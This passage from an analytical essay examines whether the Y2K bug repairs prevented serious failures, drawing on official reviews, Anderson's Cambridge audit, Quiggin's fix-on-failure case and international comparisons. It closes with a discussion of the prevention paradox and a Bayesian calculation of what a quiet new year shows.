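| Willies | Partly: a real defect with inflated fears | Companies are exploiting fear of AI |
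| Huber | No: engineers had to fix old code, and did | Engineers usually deal with well-known dangers in time |
| Noonan | Title implies yes; text allows that remedies worked | AI is a real danger and needs the same attention |
| Mogull | No | Countries should organise against AI-enabled attacks as they did against Y2K |
| Loeb | No | Dependence on AI deserves more attention than doomsday |

Even the sceptics do not agree that the bug was harmless. Huber and Willies both mock the alarm but accept that the fault was real. A fault can be real without threatening disaster, however, and these writers mostly assert that the repairs were necessary or unnecessary without comparing repaired systems with unrepaired ones.

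If the Y2K repairs proved needless, that would weaken Mogull's argument most. Y2K would still show that countries can organise a huge technical effort, but not that the effort prevented anything. Part of his argument would stand, because researchers can show that a vulnerability is dangerous by using it to break into a test system. Loeb's argument would be weakened less, since society depended on computers however serious the date faults were. If the repairs did prevent a disaster, Price could no longer use Y2K as an example of a baseless scare.

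## Did the repairs prevent serious failures?

People who say that the repairs were necessary may be making any of three claims. The first is that many systems contained the bug. The second is that those systems would have lost money or harmed people if nobody had repaired them. The third and strongest is that the result would have been catastrophic, with banking, power or other essential services failing for a long time. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a common fault can be trivial and a harmful one can still fall far short of a disaster. If leaving the bug alone would have been harmful but not catastrophic, Pinker was wrong to compare the repairers to a man selling elephant-repellent powder, but right that no apocalypse was coming.

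### How common the fault was

Large organisations that searched for the fault found a lot of it. British government departments had to check more than 300,000 critical systems, according to *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK Government's review of its own programme. The Ministry of Defence alone had 1,350 people working on the problem at the peak and spent about £150 million. Koskinen, the head of Clinton's Y2K council, said in an interview on 18 January 2000 that Los Angeles County had gone through thousands of systems and concluded that, without corrections, it could not have paid its staff or its benefit claimants. The interview appears in *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000), the newsletter of the National Communications System, a federal body responsible for emergency telecommunications.

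Embedded chips turned out to be much less of a problem than expected. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the rate at 0.001 per cent, based on tests in the last three months of 1999. Koskinen estimated that there were 30 to 50 billion chips in the world. The experts' projection would therefore mean at least 600 million failures, and the test rate 300,000 to 500,000.

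| What people checked | Share affected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County's computer systems | About 60% would have stopped | Koskinen, in National Communications System |
| Ministry of Defence systems | 35% needed fixing; 18% needed major work | UK Government |
| Shop terminals for Visa cards | 10% could not handle cards expiring after 1999 | Thomas |
| Kraft's industrial controllers | About 0.4% had a date fault | Thomas |
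| Embedded chips | 0.001% expected to fail | Senate committee |

These figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a system that needed fixing would not necessarily have stopped working. It is unclear whether the Ministry of Defence's percentages refer to the 30,000 systems it thought vulnerable or only to the 1,700 critical to its work. But the differences between the rows are too large for these uncertainties to explain. The fault was common in big administrative systems and rare in simple devices.

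Koskinen gave the example of airport runway lights. The chips in the lights did not use the date, but the control system that switched the lights on and off in cycles did. Engineers also worried about lifts, until about a year of testing showed that lifts had no problem. Since the lifts needed no repairs, this is good evidence that the fear about lifts on Pinker's list was mistaken.

Other tests in which nothing went wrong are harder to interpret. A committee of the American telecommunications industry simulated the date change on equipment representing local, long-distance, wireless and foreign networks, and found no faults related to the year 2000. The US Navy showed Senate staff a successful rehearsal of the date change during battle group operations in 1999. Telephone companies and the armed forces had already done much of their repair work by the time of these tests, so the results show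 that the systems were ready, but not that they would have worked without the repairs.

The published examples may also make the fault look more common or more serious than it was, because companies that found something alarming had more reason to publicise it than companies that spent millions and found little. Anderson (1999) complained in *The Millennium Bug* that many organisations had spent a fortune but refused to share their findings. The Ministry of Defence's percentages are less open to this objection than individual anecdotes, because they include the systems that needed no repair. Overall, the evidence that the bug was widespread is strong for business and government software but weak for embedded chips.

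### What happened when the fault was left alone

Thomas describes several faults that engineers found before they could do harm. The Ministry of Defence found one in the field equipment that activates Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. It would have left the missiles unable to fire back at an attacker. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering control. BP's exploration business found a fault on its oil platforms and told its consultants that this discovery alone justified the whole programme. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut the reactor down.

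Thomas gives few technical details, so it is difficult to judge how much damage these faults would have done. The Rapier fault would have mattered only if someone had attacked Britain before engineers corrected it. The Swedish reactor stopped, which would have reduced the utility's electricity output, but it did not melt down. Both faults were worth finding, though they were less dramatic than the predictions newspapers printed.

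An actual accident at an aluminium plant gives a better idea of the cost. The plant's controllers calculated a date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was 0, but the program accepted only positive numbers. The controllers shut the plant down at once, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the controls by hand, saving millions of dollars.

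The International Y2K Cooperation Center's account, which Thomas quotes, places the first plant in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand in another. New Zealand is more likely, because the day begins earlier there than in Tasmania, while in Western Australia it begins later. The fault involved leap years, not the change of century, but it shows that a trivial mistake in date arithmetic could do expensive physical damage and that a warning could prevent such damage.

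Visa estimated that 1.3 million shops and other outlets worldwide could not process cards expiring in 2000. It asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a time, and later threatened to fine banks that had not updated their terminals. Without those measures, many customers would have had valid cards refused well before the new year. In the last days of December 1999, some terminals in British shops, made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC, did reject valid cards. They were programmed to look four working days ahead, so they were already handling dates in 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

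The Senate committee also listed failures at organisations that had not installed an available repair. Merchants who had ignored a free upgrade to the payment software CyberCash charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open any of its accounts because it had not upgraded its accounting program. In Kazakhstan, lift and air-conditioning controls in government buildings failed for the same reason. These cases show more directly than most what the repairs prevented, because the supplier had already fixed the fault and it affected only customers who had not installed the fix. The failures were expensive and annoying, but not catastrophic.

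### The most serious failures

The worst known harm came from the Down's syndrome tests. A computer system called PathLAN, used in nine British hospitals, had worked properly for ten years, but from January 2000 it got women's dates of birth wrong. The chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the wrong dates produced wrong estimates of the risk. According to Thomas, some of the more than 150 women affected were at high risk but were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that unusually many babies were being born with the condition.

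The National Health Service began its repair programme in early 1996, after running into date problems in its screening systems. It still missed this fault, which suggests that faults of this kind would have done more harm if nobody had looked for them. They can go unnoticed for months because the system keeps producing plausible but wrong results instead of stopping, which would get attention immediately.

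According to Thomas, a faulty repair caused the loss of American satellite intelligence, so this failure counts as a harm of the repairs and does not show what the bug would have done without them. The Senate committee included the failure in its list, which it had not been able to verify, and placed it in a ground station. Thomas adds that after the first two and a half hours, the Pentagon received only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days.

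The repairs caused other failures too. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes intended to prevent date faults. An Australian utility replaced its systems so badly that it could not issue accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government. An assessment of the repairs should subtract the failures they caused from those they prevented.

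Nuclear power stations had many faults, but most were small. The Senate committee listed problems in Japan with weather monitoring at the Shika plant, an electrical substation at Onagawa, and systems at the Tokyo Electric Power Company that stored data and showed the position of control rods. It described the faults at seven American plants as minor and outside the safety systems. The most serious fault it listed was in Ukraine, where a system failure cut a plant's output by 45 per cent.

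However, Thomas lists 15 reactor shut-downs in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee's list includes faults at plants in all four countries but no shut-downs. Perhaps someone counted every reactor with a fault, and a later writer assumed they had all shut down. The figure is too unreliable to show that the bug threatened the electricity supply.

### Could people have waited and fixed what broke?

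Repairing systems in advance was worthwhile only if waiting to repair them until they failed would have been worse. Many of the failures in January 2000 suggest that waiting would have worked well enough. The chocolate company Godiva lost all its systems, including the tills in its New York shop, but had them back within three hours. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, by one day.

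But conditions for these repairs were favourable, because organisations had extra staff on duty and few faults to fix. Even so, some repairs took much longer. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch computers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. If most organisations had waited for failures before making repairs, they would all have needed programmers in the same week.

Large organisations could not have made the repairs quickly. Koskinen said in the interview that big banks had millions of lines of code to correct and needed several years. The US government had started coordinated work in 1995, and its programmers were still working as fast as they could in mid-1999. He accepted that smaller organisations with simpler systems could leave the work until late and still manage.

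The Inland Revenue, the British tax authority, is one of the few organisations with an estimate of the cost of waiting. It spent £30 million on the bug. If its main collection systems had failed, the government would have received £10 to £15 million less each day, and dealing with the failure could have cost up to £300 million, ten times as much as the repairs. At that cost, the repairs were worth making if the chance of failure without them was greater than one in ten. The UK Government does not show how it reached the estimate, and had an interest in a high one. But tax collection depends heavily on dates, so a chance of more than one in ten is easy to believe.

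There is therefore a fairly strong case that leaving the bug would have been costly for governments, banks and other organisations with large, old systems. The case is much weaker for small firms with a few personal computers. Some of the money spent may also have been wasted. Thomas describes suppliers that made customers upgrade unnecessarily, and some that refused to certify equipment even though they knew it had never contained a clock.

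### What the official reviews concluded

The Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". It found that people had reported hundreds of computer problems since 1 January, but that most were quickly corrected and none had caused serious disruption. It judged the effort justified and the spending necessary.

In a critique of Pinker, Torres quoted a video about this report but did not include the senators' evidence. The committee said that "testimony and available research during 1998 and early 1999" had convinced it that the threat was real, so it was relying on what experts had said before 2000. That is a good reason to think people acted sensibly given what they knew, but a weaker reason to think a crisis was coming, especially since the committee also reported that the early estimates for embedded chips were far too high. The committee's findings also contain no estimate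 of overspending, although the video attributed one of 30 per cent to the committee.

The committee acknowledged that it had not been able to verify each incident on its list of failures or establish that the bug caused it. Some entries, such as a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, may have had nothing to do with dates. Other failures are probably missing. Britain was among 32 countries that officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported several there. Surveys in the committee's list found that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had computer failures. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

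A subcommittee of the House of Representatives also concluded that federal agencies had not wasted their money. Its chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private companies had spent heavily too, and that their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) calls this independent proof. The argument has some force, but the companies' decisions were not independent of the alarm. By 1997 most audit firms had warned their clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose important systems were uncertified, so a board could have good reasons to pay even if it doubted the danger.

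Nearly all the reviewers had run or overseen the work. Bennett's committee had held 35 hearings and written hundreds of letters urging organisations to act. Margaret Beckett, who wrote in the foreword to the British review that the hard work had paid off, had chaired the group of ministers in charge of the programme. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, praised Koskinen's council for focusing attention on the problem, but had itself published guides to assessing and testing systems. The council, formally the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, published its own final report, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March 2000. According to the IT Law Wiki, the report covers the size of the challenge, the council's organisation and initiatives, and the overall results.

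These people had better information than anyone else, and the Senate committee published findings that weakened its own case. But none of them had much reason to ask whether a smaller effort would have been enough. Their reviews are useful sources on what failed and what it took to repair it, though they are closer to testimony from one side on whether the whole effort was needed.

### Would it have been a catastrophe?

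Koskinen made the strongest claim by an official. Asked in January 2000 what would have happened if all work had stopped in early 1998, he replied that "the world as we knew it would end". He meant mainly the financial system. He said the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, banks would have struggled to work out what they owed and were owed, and payroll systems would have failed. He thought telephone networks and some power systems would have got worse over time.

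Koskinen, the chairman of the Y2K Council, was not a habitual alarmist. He told the House on 4 November 1999 that "not every system will be fixed", but that the country's electricity, telephone, financial and main transport networks would make the transition successfully (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). He was right, but someone who thought the networks had never been in danger would have predicted the same result, so we cannot infer from his success what would have happened without the repairs.

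In the interview, Koskinen gave three reasons for his view. The first was what experts had told him two years earlier. The second was a list of about 90 failures around the world, which he took as a sign of what would have happened without the repairs. The third was that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of felt that it had wasted its money or could have managed with half as much. Those companies had chosen to spend the money, so they were unlikely to say otherwise. Koskinen added that he did not think anyone who had worked on the problem doubted that it was a major one, but Anderson, whose department had examined Cambridge University's systems, did doubt it.

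The list of 90 failures can support either side. A sceptic can say that these faults, which organisations had left in place, did little damage. The repairers can reply that organisations had dealt with their most important systems first, so the remaining faults were bound to be less harmful. This reply is reasonable, because the Senate committee noted that some organisations had postponed repairs to less critical systems. But if it is right, the minor failures of January 2000 are a poor guide to how the important systems would have behaved without repairs, and they can't support Koskinen's prediction either.

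A catastrophe would also have required failures to spread from one organisation to another. Because of this risk, the British government had the consultants Ernst & Young map the services that daily life depended on. They identified 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones. A map like this can show that water companies need electricity and that power companies need telephones, but not how likely any of these services is to fail.

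Thomas, who believes that the repairs were necessary, concluded afterwards that systems "were actually not as tightly interdependent as had been feared". If one supplier failed, its customers could often turn to another. He also thinks that failures did not spread because the largest companies in the main supply chains had given priority to their repairs. Both explanations are plausible. If the looser connections between systems mattered more, society would have coped with many more faults than it faced, but if the large companies' repairs mattered more, they may have prevented something much worse.

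The case that a catastrophe would have happened without the repairs is strongest for banking. Banks calculate interest and debts from dates, exchange the results with each other, and handle far too many transactions to process by hand. They also needed years to correct their programs. If several large banks had lost track of what they owed on the same day, the damage could have spread well beyond them. The case is weaker for electricity and telephones, because most embedded chips did not use the date and even Koskinen expected a gradual decline.

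Even for banking, however, the claim rests on the judgement of people who knew the systems, and there was no unrepaired major bank for comparison. The evidence suggests that a serious financial crisis was possible without the repairs, but it does not show that one would have occurred, let alone the collapse of civilisation that survivalists expected.

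## Why did countries and businesses that prepared little have so few failures?

Every major bank worked on the bug, but many small firms did almost nothing about it, and some countries did much less than the United States or Britain. These firms and countries also had few serious failures. Pinker mentions this without giving figures, and it is the strongest evidence that the bug was a false alarm. Ross Anderson and John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, made the case in more detail. Anderson published his argument in December 1999, so he could not have fitted it to the result.

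### What Anderson found at Cambridge

In July 1998 Anderson told a seminar of Cambridge University staff what he thought the bug might do to Britain. He gave four rough probabilities, and thought most engineers working on the problem would have said much the same:

- about 5 per cent for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banks or of welfare payments
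- about 15 per cent for lesser but still significant disruption, such as local utilities failing in some parts of the country
- about 60 per cent for indirect disruption caused by business failures overseas, such as a shortage of memory chips or a fall in the stock market
- about 20 per cent for no measurable damage to the economy

Anderson therefore worried mostly about other countries. British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending more than £100 million, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, which used similar equipment, were doing nothing. He thought the two groups could not both be right.

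The University then carried out an audit. Each of its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges listed its systems, picked out the critical ones, and tested them or asked the supplier about them. Some of these bodies treat hospital patients, some run particle accelerators, and the colleges are much like hotels. Most of their systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the rest into five categories.

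| Affected systems | Examples |
|---|---|
| Would work once someone reset the date by hand | Mostly personal computers, and some pH meters |
| Would fail in a way that users said did not matter | A heart monitor that put the wrong date on its tape |
| Would inconvenience only the researchers who had built them | Home-made scientific instruments |
| Would have failed without a software patch, which the supplier delivered in time | NMR scanners and all the other major equipment affected |
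| Would fail and could not be patched, so the University replaced them | Radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms |

Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found would have seriously harmed the University's operations, even if staff had ignored them until January 2000. Staff could work around each failure in the last category. If an electronic door-entry system broke, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The worst case was an old accounting system that the University had tried and failed to replace in time. Staff patched the central part, but several departments still had faulty systems connected to it. Those departments could run two copies, one for orders placed in 1999 and one for orders placed in 2000, or go back to writing cheques by hand.

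Anderson wrote that the University would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that its work had been "instructive rather than effective". His conclusion was only about Cambridge, and even there it depends on the NMR scanners, which would have failed if their manufacturers had not written patches. The patches did not surprise Anderson, since customers would have sued the manufacturers otherwise. His audit is therefore good evidence that a customer could safely have done very little, provided that manufacturers fixed their products.

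The audit relied on departments' own reports, which contained errors. One department listed two identical instruments, one as safe and the other as awaiting a call from the manufacturer. But most of the errors exaggerated the problem, because departments saw a chance to get new equipment, including a microwave oven in one case. If anything, this strengthens Anderson's conclusion.

He thought it applied to most small firms, which could return to manual accounting overnight. In his view, the average owner who had done nothing had probably acted rationally. He also had evidence that firms can survive the loss of their computers. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Sellers of backup services had long claimed that the average firm could not last long without its computers, but nobody reported that any of these firms had gone out of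 business. The comparison with Y2K is imperfect, because a bombed firm could buy a replacement that worked, while a replacement with the same date fault would also fail.

Anderson did not extend his conclusion to banks. He had worked at one in 1986, when his manager warned that its new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The bank went ahead anyway and later spent a fortune correcting it. He knew of financial systems that would stop trading if they failed and that staff could not repair quickly. In December 1999, he still thought that some countries had left their repairs too late to avoid disruption to utilities, and that a few governments might fall. Although he was a sceptic, he expected the unprepared countries to do worse than they did.

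### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on making systems compliant was wasted. He thought that fix on failure, leaving a system alone until it breaks and then repairing it, would have been enough for most systems. Organisations were used to computer faults and had ways of working around them. Designers of critical equipment made it fail safely, so that level crossing barriers, for example, drop if the power goes off. Dates were also so easy to get wrong that a competent designer would not let anything vital depend on them. Quiggin assumed that every leap year had produced many wrong dates, none serious enough to report. The aluminium plant that shut down on the last day of 1996 is a counterexample, though apparently a rare one.

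He also argued that people could have known this by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, because many programs would already be handling dates in 2000. That left about twice as many for 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The argument is weakened by the fact that organisations had often started their repairs with the systems that handled dates furthest in the future. The lack of critical failures in 1999 could therefore mean either that the repairs were working or that the danger was small.

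Quiggin, like Pinker, relied mainly on what happened to countries and businesses that had prepared little. In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005) he called the small number of failures in countries that had done almost nothing "clear evidence that the risks were overstated". He made a similar argument about small firms, using the final report of the President's Council, which Koskinen chaired. In surveys taken before the new year, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had date failures, yet the public had noticed almost none of them. The Council took this to mean that most failures could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone, while Quiggin took it to mean that most small businesses had waited for systems to fail and then fixed them successfully.

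The Council was more cautious. It admitted that it was difficult to tell how many small businesses had had trouble, because the country had over 23 million of them and they did not report regularly. Quiggin's essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, says the Council concluded that fix on failure had been right for small businesses. But the passage he quoted in 2004 supports the policy without recommending it.

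He always made an exception for critical systems. Blogging as John Q (2006), he wrote in *The misallocation of scepticism* that fix on failure would have sufficed for "all but the most mission-critical of systems". In the comments under the later essay, he accepted that the repairs had been a success for programmers in big organisations that relied on correct dates. He objected to treating every organisation the same way. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and it was advised to check even the microwave ovens.

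He and Koskinen therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the January 2000 interview, printed in full in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen also accepted late, ad hoc repairs everywhere except in organisations with large systems.

One commenter on the 2006 post objected that companies would all have needed repairers at once, and guessed that a repair costs about ten times as much after a failure as before it. Another, who had worked for a firm that checked programs for date faults, had seen around 10,000 in eight months but still thought they were "just noise" compared with all the other bugs companies deal with.

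### How little did the unprepared countries do?

Some countries said to have done nothing did quite a lot. A public relations man quoted by Ambasna-Jones thanked Italy, which he said "did absolutely nothing", for showing that the whole thing was a farce. But Thomas reproduces an estimate by the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the bug in 1999. Italy's official committee did not meet until that February, when few Italians knew what the bug was, and it concentrated on critical systems. Italy is therefore a better example of Quiggin's policy than of doing nothing.

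The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared countries of different sizes by dividing each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers. The results for 50 countries ranged from $318 a line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The United States spent about $195 and Italy $97.

Italy may have been even further behind in total spending, because the Americans started years earlier. The Senate committee cites another IDC estimate, that the United States spent $134 billion in all, or about $780 a line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, its total per line was only about an eighth of that.

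| Country | Preparation | Failures listed by Thomas or the Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | $97 a line in 1999 | Court computers in Naples and Venice; a court in Bari lost its data for 1999; billing faults at Telecom Italia |
| South Korea | Some large companies were doing nothing when Anderson asked | Heating failed in about 900 homes; a court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900 |
| Russia | Less per head than the United States, according to most analysts | The Kremlin press office could not send email |
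| Czech Republic | Same as South Korea | Taxi meters and the land registry |
| Bulgaria | $2 a line in 1999 | Internet servers went down shortly after midnight |

These data are poor. The number of telephone lines is a crude measure of how many computers a country had, and Anderson was reporting what his contacts told him before 2000, so the Korean and Czech companies may have started work later. The lists of failures include only what journalists and governments noticed and chose to publish. Nobody counted failures in the same way everywhere, so the table can't show whether Italy had more failures for its size than Sweden.

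But they are good enough to show that no catastrophe happened. A long blackout in Italy or a collapse of the Russian banks would have been impossible to hide. Before the date, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks, and several Western governments planned to evacuate diplomatic staff from Eastern Europe. Those fears were mistaken, and the Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

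### Testing the explanations

One explanation is that poorer countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that most developing countries had analogue power and telephone systems, with gauges instead of digital readouts, so there was little in them for the bug to affect. Even before the date change, according to the E-Commerce Times, the Cooperation Center expected only moderate effects, partly because the use of digital controls was limited.

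If poorer countries had few failures because they relied less on computers, the failures they did have should mostly have been in digital systems, such as payments and records. The Senate committee's list broadly fits, with pension payments going wrong in Belarus and cash machines refusing customers in Indonesia. But nobody tested this explanation properly, and the committee admitted that little was known about how automated other countries' infrastructure was. It also doesn't explain why Italy had few failures, since, as Quiggin says, computers were everywhere there.

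Some countries and businesses that prepared little may have had few failures because they bought computers late, and so had newer systems with fewer faults. A programmer's blog post, *Y2K: What Went Right?*, says that most software for personal computers was written in languages that were not vulnerable. If newer systems were safer, failures should have been most common where systems were oldest. Quiggin pointed out that, on the standard account of the bug, the worst problems should have been in the least advanced of the countries that used computers widely, because they relied heavily on old systems. He took the absence of such problems as evidence against that account. But neither writer gives figures for the age of systems in different countries. Some newer equipment also had faults. Thomas notes that Windows 95 had date faults, and that the built-in software of some personal computers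 made in 1994 and 1995 reset the date to 1994 whenever they were used in 2000. This explanation probably works best for small firms, because most of the affected systems at Cambridge were personal computers that needed only to have the date corrected.

A third possibility is that the unprepared benefited from other people's repairs. Suppliers who corrected a product for American customers could send the same correction to Italy or Korea. Motorola's $225 million budget for the bug covered help for its suppliers in Asia and overtime for staff supporting radio and paging networks in Italy, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*. By mid-1999 the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency had also published a brochure on which systems in a chemical plant were at risk and how to fix them, which a plant manager anywhere could use to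 skip most of the testing.

Quiggin doubted that a country could rely on checks made elsewhere if engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices. But once someone has tested a model of lift and found it harmless, nobody else needs to test that model. He also asked why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, should not have waited and benefited in the same way. This is a better objection, because although somebody had to go first, not every country that did so needed to.

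If shared repairs protected the unprepared, standard products should have worked well in all countries, while software that organisations wrote for themselves should have failed where nobody repaired it. The equipment at Cambridge fits the first prediction. Nobody seems to have checked the second, which matters more because the most important banking and government programs were often written in-house.

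Late starters may also have repaired such programs cheaply in the last months of 1999. Repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but a few pennies by late 1999, so $2 spent in Bulgaria then may have bought as much of this work as $50 or more in 1996. The Senate committee suggested, without giving measurements, that people had underestimated how much work countries did in November and December. Quiggin claimed, also without measurements, that Eastern European countries did little or no additional work in the second half of 1999.

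The committee said that most repairs abroad were temporary, with staff simply setting the computer's clock back. Iraq did this with the system controlling its oil export pipeline. Setting the clock to a year in the 20th century prevents errors caused by treating 2000 as 1900, but the computer then prints the wrong date, which someone eventually has to correct. This helps explain why the unprepared had few failures, but it does little to justify expensive repairs. If setting back a clock was enough to keep many systems running, their owners did not need to rewrite the software before 2000.

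Other organisations repaired their systems after they failed, or managed without them. Grenada, for example, processed customs by hand. If this was common, there should have been many short failures in January, especially among the least prepared. Seventy per cent of American companies had already had failures that nobody noticed, which shows how easily organisations could hide and repair them. But those companies made their repairs while programmers were available, so we cannot tell from them, or from the unprepared countries, what would have happened if everyone had waited.

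Finally, many failures may have gone unreported. If so, surveys should find more failures than official accounts record, as they did in Britain. The Senate committee also listed faults in the finance, personnel or production systems of more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France, but did not say how serious the faults were or how well the firms had prepared. So Pinker was probably wrong to claim that the unprepared had no problems. But companies can conceal only failures that do not interrupt service to their customers for long, and such failures are no evidence that a catastrophe was close.

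A simpler explanation than any of these is that most date faults did little harm even when nobody repaired them. The best test of this may be a comparison Anderson came across between two water companies. His local company was spending about £30 million on the bug, while a similar one in the north of England was spending about 1 per cent of that. He doubted that their systems differed enough to justify the gap. Thomas's list of failures after 1 January 2000 includes no English water company. Lower dependence on computers can't explain this, because both companies were in the same country and industry. The northern company might have spent more later, or borrowed what others had learned, but it is hard to believe that £30 million was necessary.

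Even a country that otherwise ignored the bug may have repaired its main financial systems. Central banks around the world worked together on the bug through their joint organisation in Basel, and Koskinen said that they tried to include every central bank and market regulator. Comparing Italy with the United States therefore gives little evidence of what would have happened if large banks had not repaired their programs.

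### Which spending does the comparison call into question?

The effort to make small businesses prepare is the hardest to justify. The British government allocated £70 million in its 1998 budget to help small and medium-sized firms develop the skills to deal with the bug, but Anderson thought pushing them to act was misplaced. Most could have waited for their suppliers' corrections, reset a few clocks and kept paper copies of important records. Exceptions included firms that depended on a particular machine or on software with a known fault. If a patch was available for the software, installing it was cheap.

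Organisations also wasted money by asking the same questions. The Medical Devices Agency refused to collect equipment makers' answers in one place because it thought it would be irresponsible to pass on claims it could not verify. Hundreds of British hospitals and research institutes therefore wrote separately to the same makers and got evasive replies. Much of the checking of embedded systems was also duplicated. The first tests of lifts were useful because nobody knew whether the bug would affect them, but later owners could have relied on the results.

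The value of the earliest repair work is harder to doubt. Manufacturers' patches protected customers who spent nothing, and companies that started early paid for the tools that made late repairs cheap. Judging each organisation's spending only by its own results makes this work seem wasteful, because it leaves out the benefit to others. The low number of failures among those who prepared little is also weak evidence that large banks or government payment systems could have waited.

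No published account divides the worldwide total between these kinds of spending, so the share that was wasted is unknown. BT, which reportedly spent about £300 million, provides one rough indication. David Quinn, who ran its systems software group, later said that about 70 per cent of the concerns about the bug had proved unfounded, but that BT could not take a chance on it.

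## What can be learned from a predicted disaster that did not happen?

Preventing a disaster also removes the evidence that it needed preventing, so the original warning looks mistaken. Many people call this the prevention paradox. A bank that repaired its faulty programs in 1998 and a bank whose programs had never been faulty would both have had a quiet new year in 2000, so nobody could tell them apart by what happened that night.

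### Rose's paradox and Merton's prophecy

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" in a different sense. As Thompson (2016) describes it, a preventive measure such as compulsory seat belts or mass immunisation can bring large benefits to a community but offer little to each person in it. Most drivers who fasten a seat belt will never have a crash in which it matters. Thompson adds that this is not obviously a paradox as philosophers use the word.

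Rose's paradox is about who benefits, and it can remain even when everybody can see that the measure works. Statisticians can count the lives that seat belts save, but each driver still gains very little on an average journey. The prevention paradox, as the term is used here, is about evidence, because nobody can count the failures that repairs prevented. Rose noticed something similar when he remarked that few patients are grateful to doctors for illnesses that never occurred.

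In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes predictions that change what happens. He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour of insolvency and all try to withdraw their money. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", now better known as a self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true. Predictions about Halley's comet have neither effect, because its orbit does not depend on what people expect.

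An unconditional forecast that the banks would collapse in January 2000 could have defeated itself by frightening the banks into making repairs. Clinton's conditional warning about Y2K did not defeat itself, because the repairs did not make it false. The prevention paradox can arise without a self-defeating prophecy. An airline that replaces worn parts on schedule may prevent crashes that nobody predicted, and it will have just as much trouble proving that it did.

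A disaster that does happen can be misleading too. Merton points out that someone whose false prediction causes itself to come true will cite events as proof that they were right all along. If frightened customers had emptied the banks in December 1999, people who had predicted a banking collapse would have looked right, even if every bank's software had worked.

### How much does a quiet outcome show?

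Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much an observation should change someone's mind. The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is near 1, the observation should barely change the odds. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for Y2K.

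Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger was real. If it was real and people made repairs, the probability of a quiet outcome is 0.9, because some repairs might have failed. If it was not real, the probability is 0.99, because something unrelated could still have gone wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, so a quiet outcome changes the odds that the danger was real from 1:1 to about 0.91:1, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 48 per cent.

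On these numbers, a quiet new year should hardly change anyone's mind. It does not show that the bug was a hoax or that the repairs worked.

The result depends on how well you expected the repairs to work. If you had thought they had only an even chance of preventing a real disaster, the probability that the danger was real would fall from 50 to 34 per cent. The quiet new year therefore counts more against people who said the repairs would come too late than against those who, like Koskinen, expected the main networks to be ready.

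Unrepaired systems are much more informative. Suppose a group of organisations made no repairs and had no serious failures. The absence of failures would be surprising if the danger was real, so it might have a probability of 0.2. If the danger was not real, the probability is still 0.99. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.2, which lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent.

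Unrepaired systems are the comparison group needed to tell whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the bug was harmless. Both theories predict that repaired systems will keep working, so observing this does not favor either one. Only the theory that the bug was harmless predicts that unrepaired systems will keep working too. Doctors who test a drug similarly leave some patients untreated to learn how many would have recovered without it.

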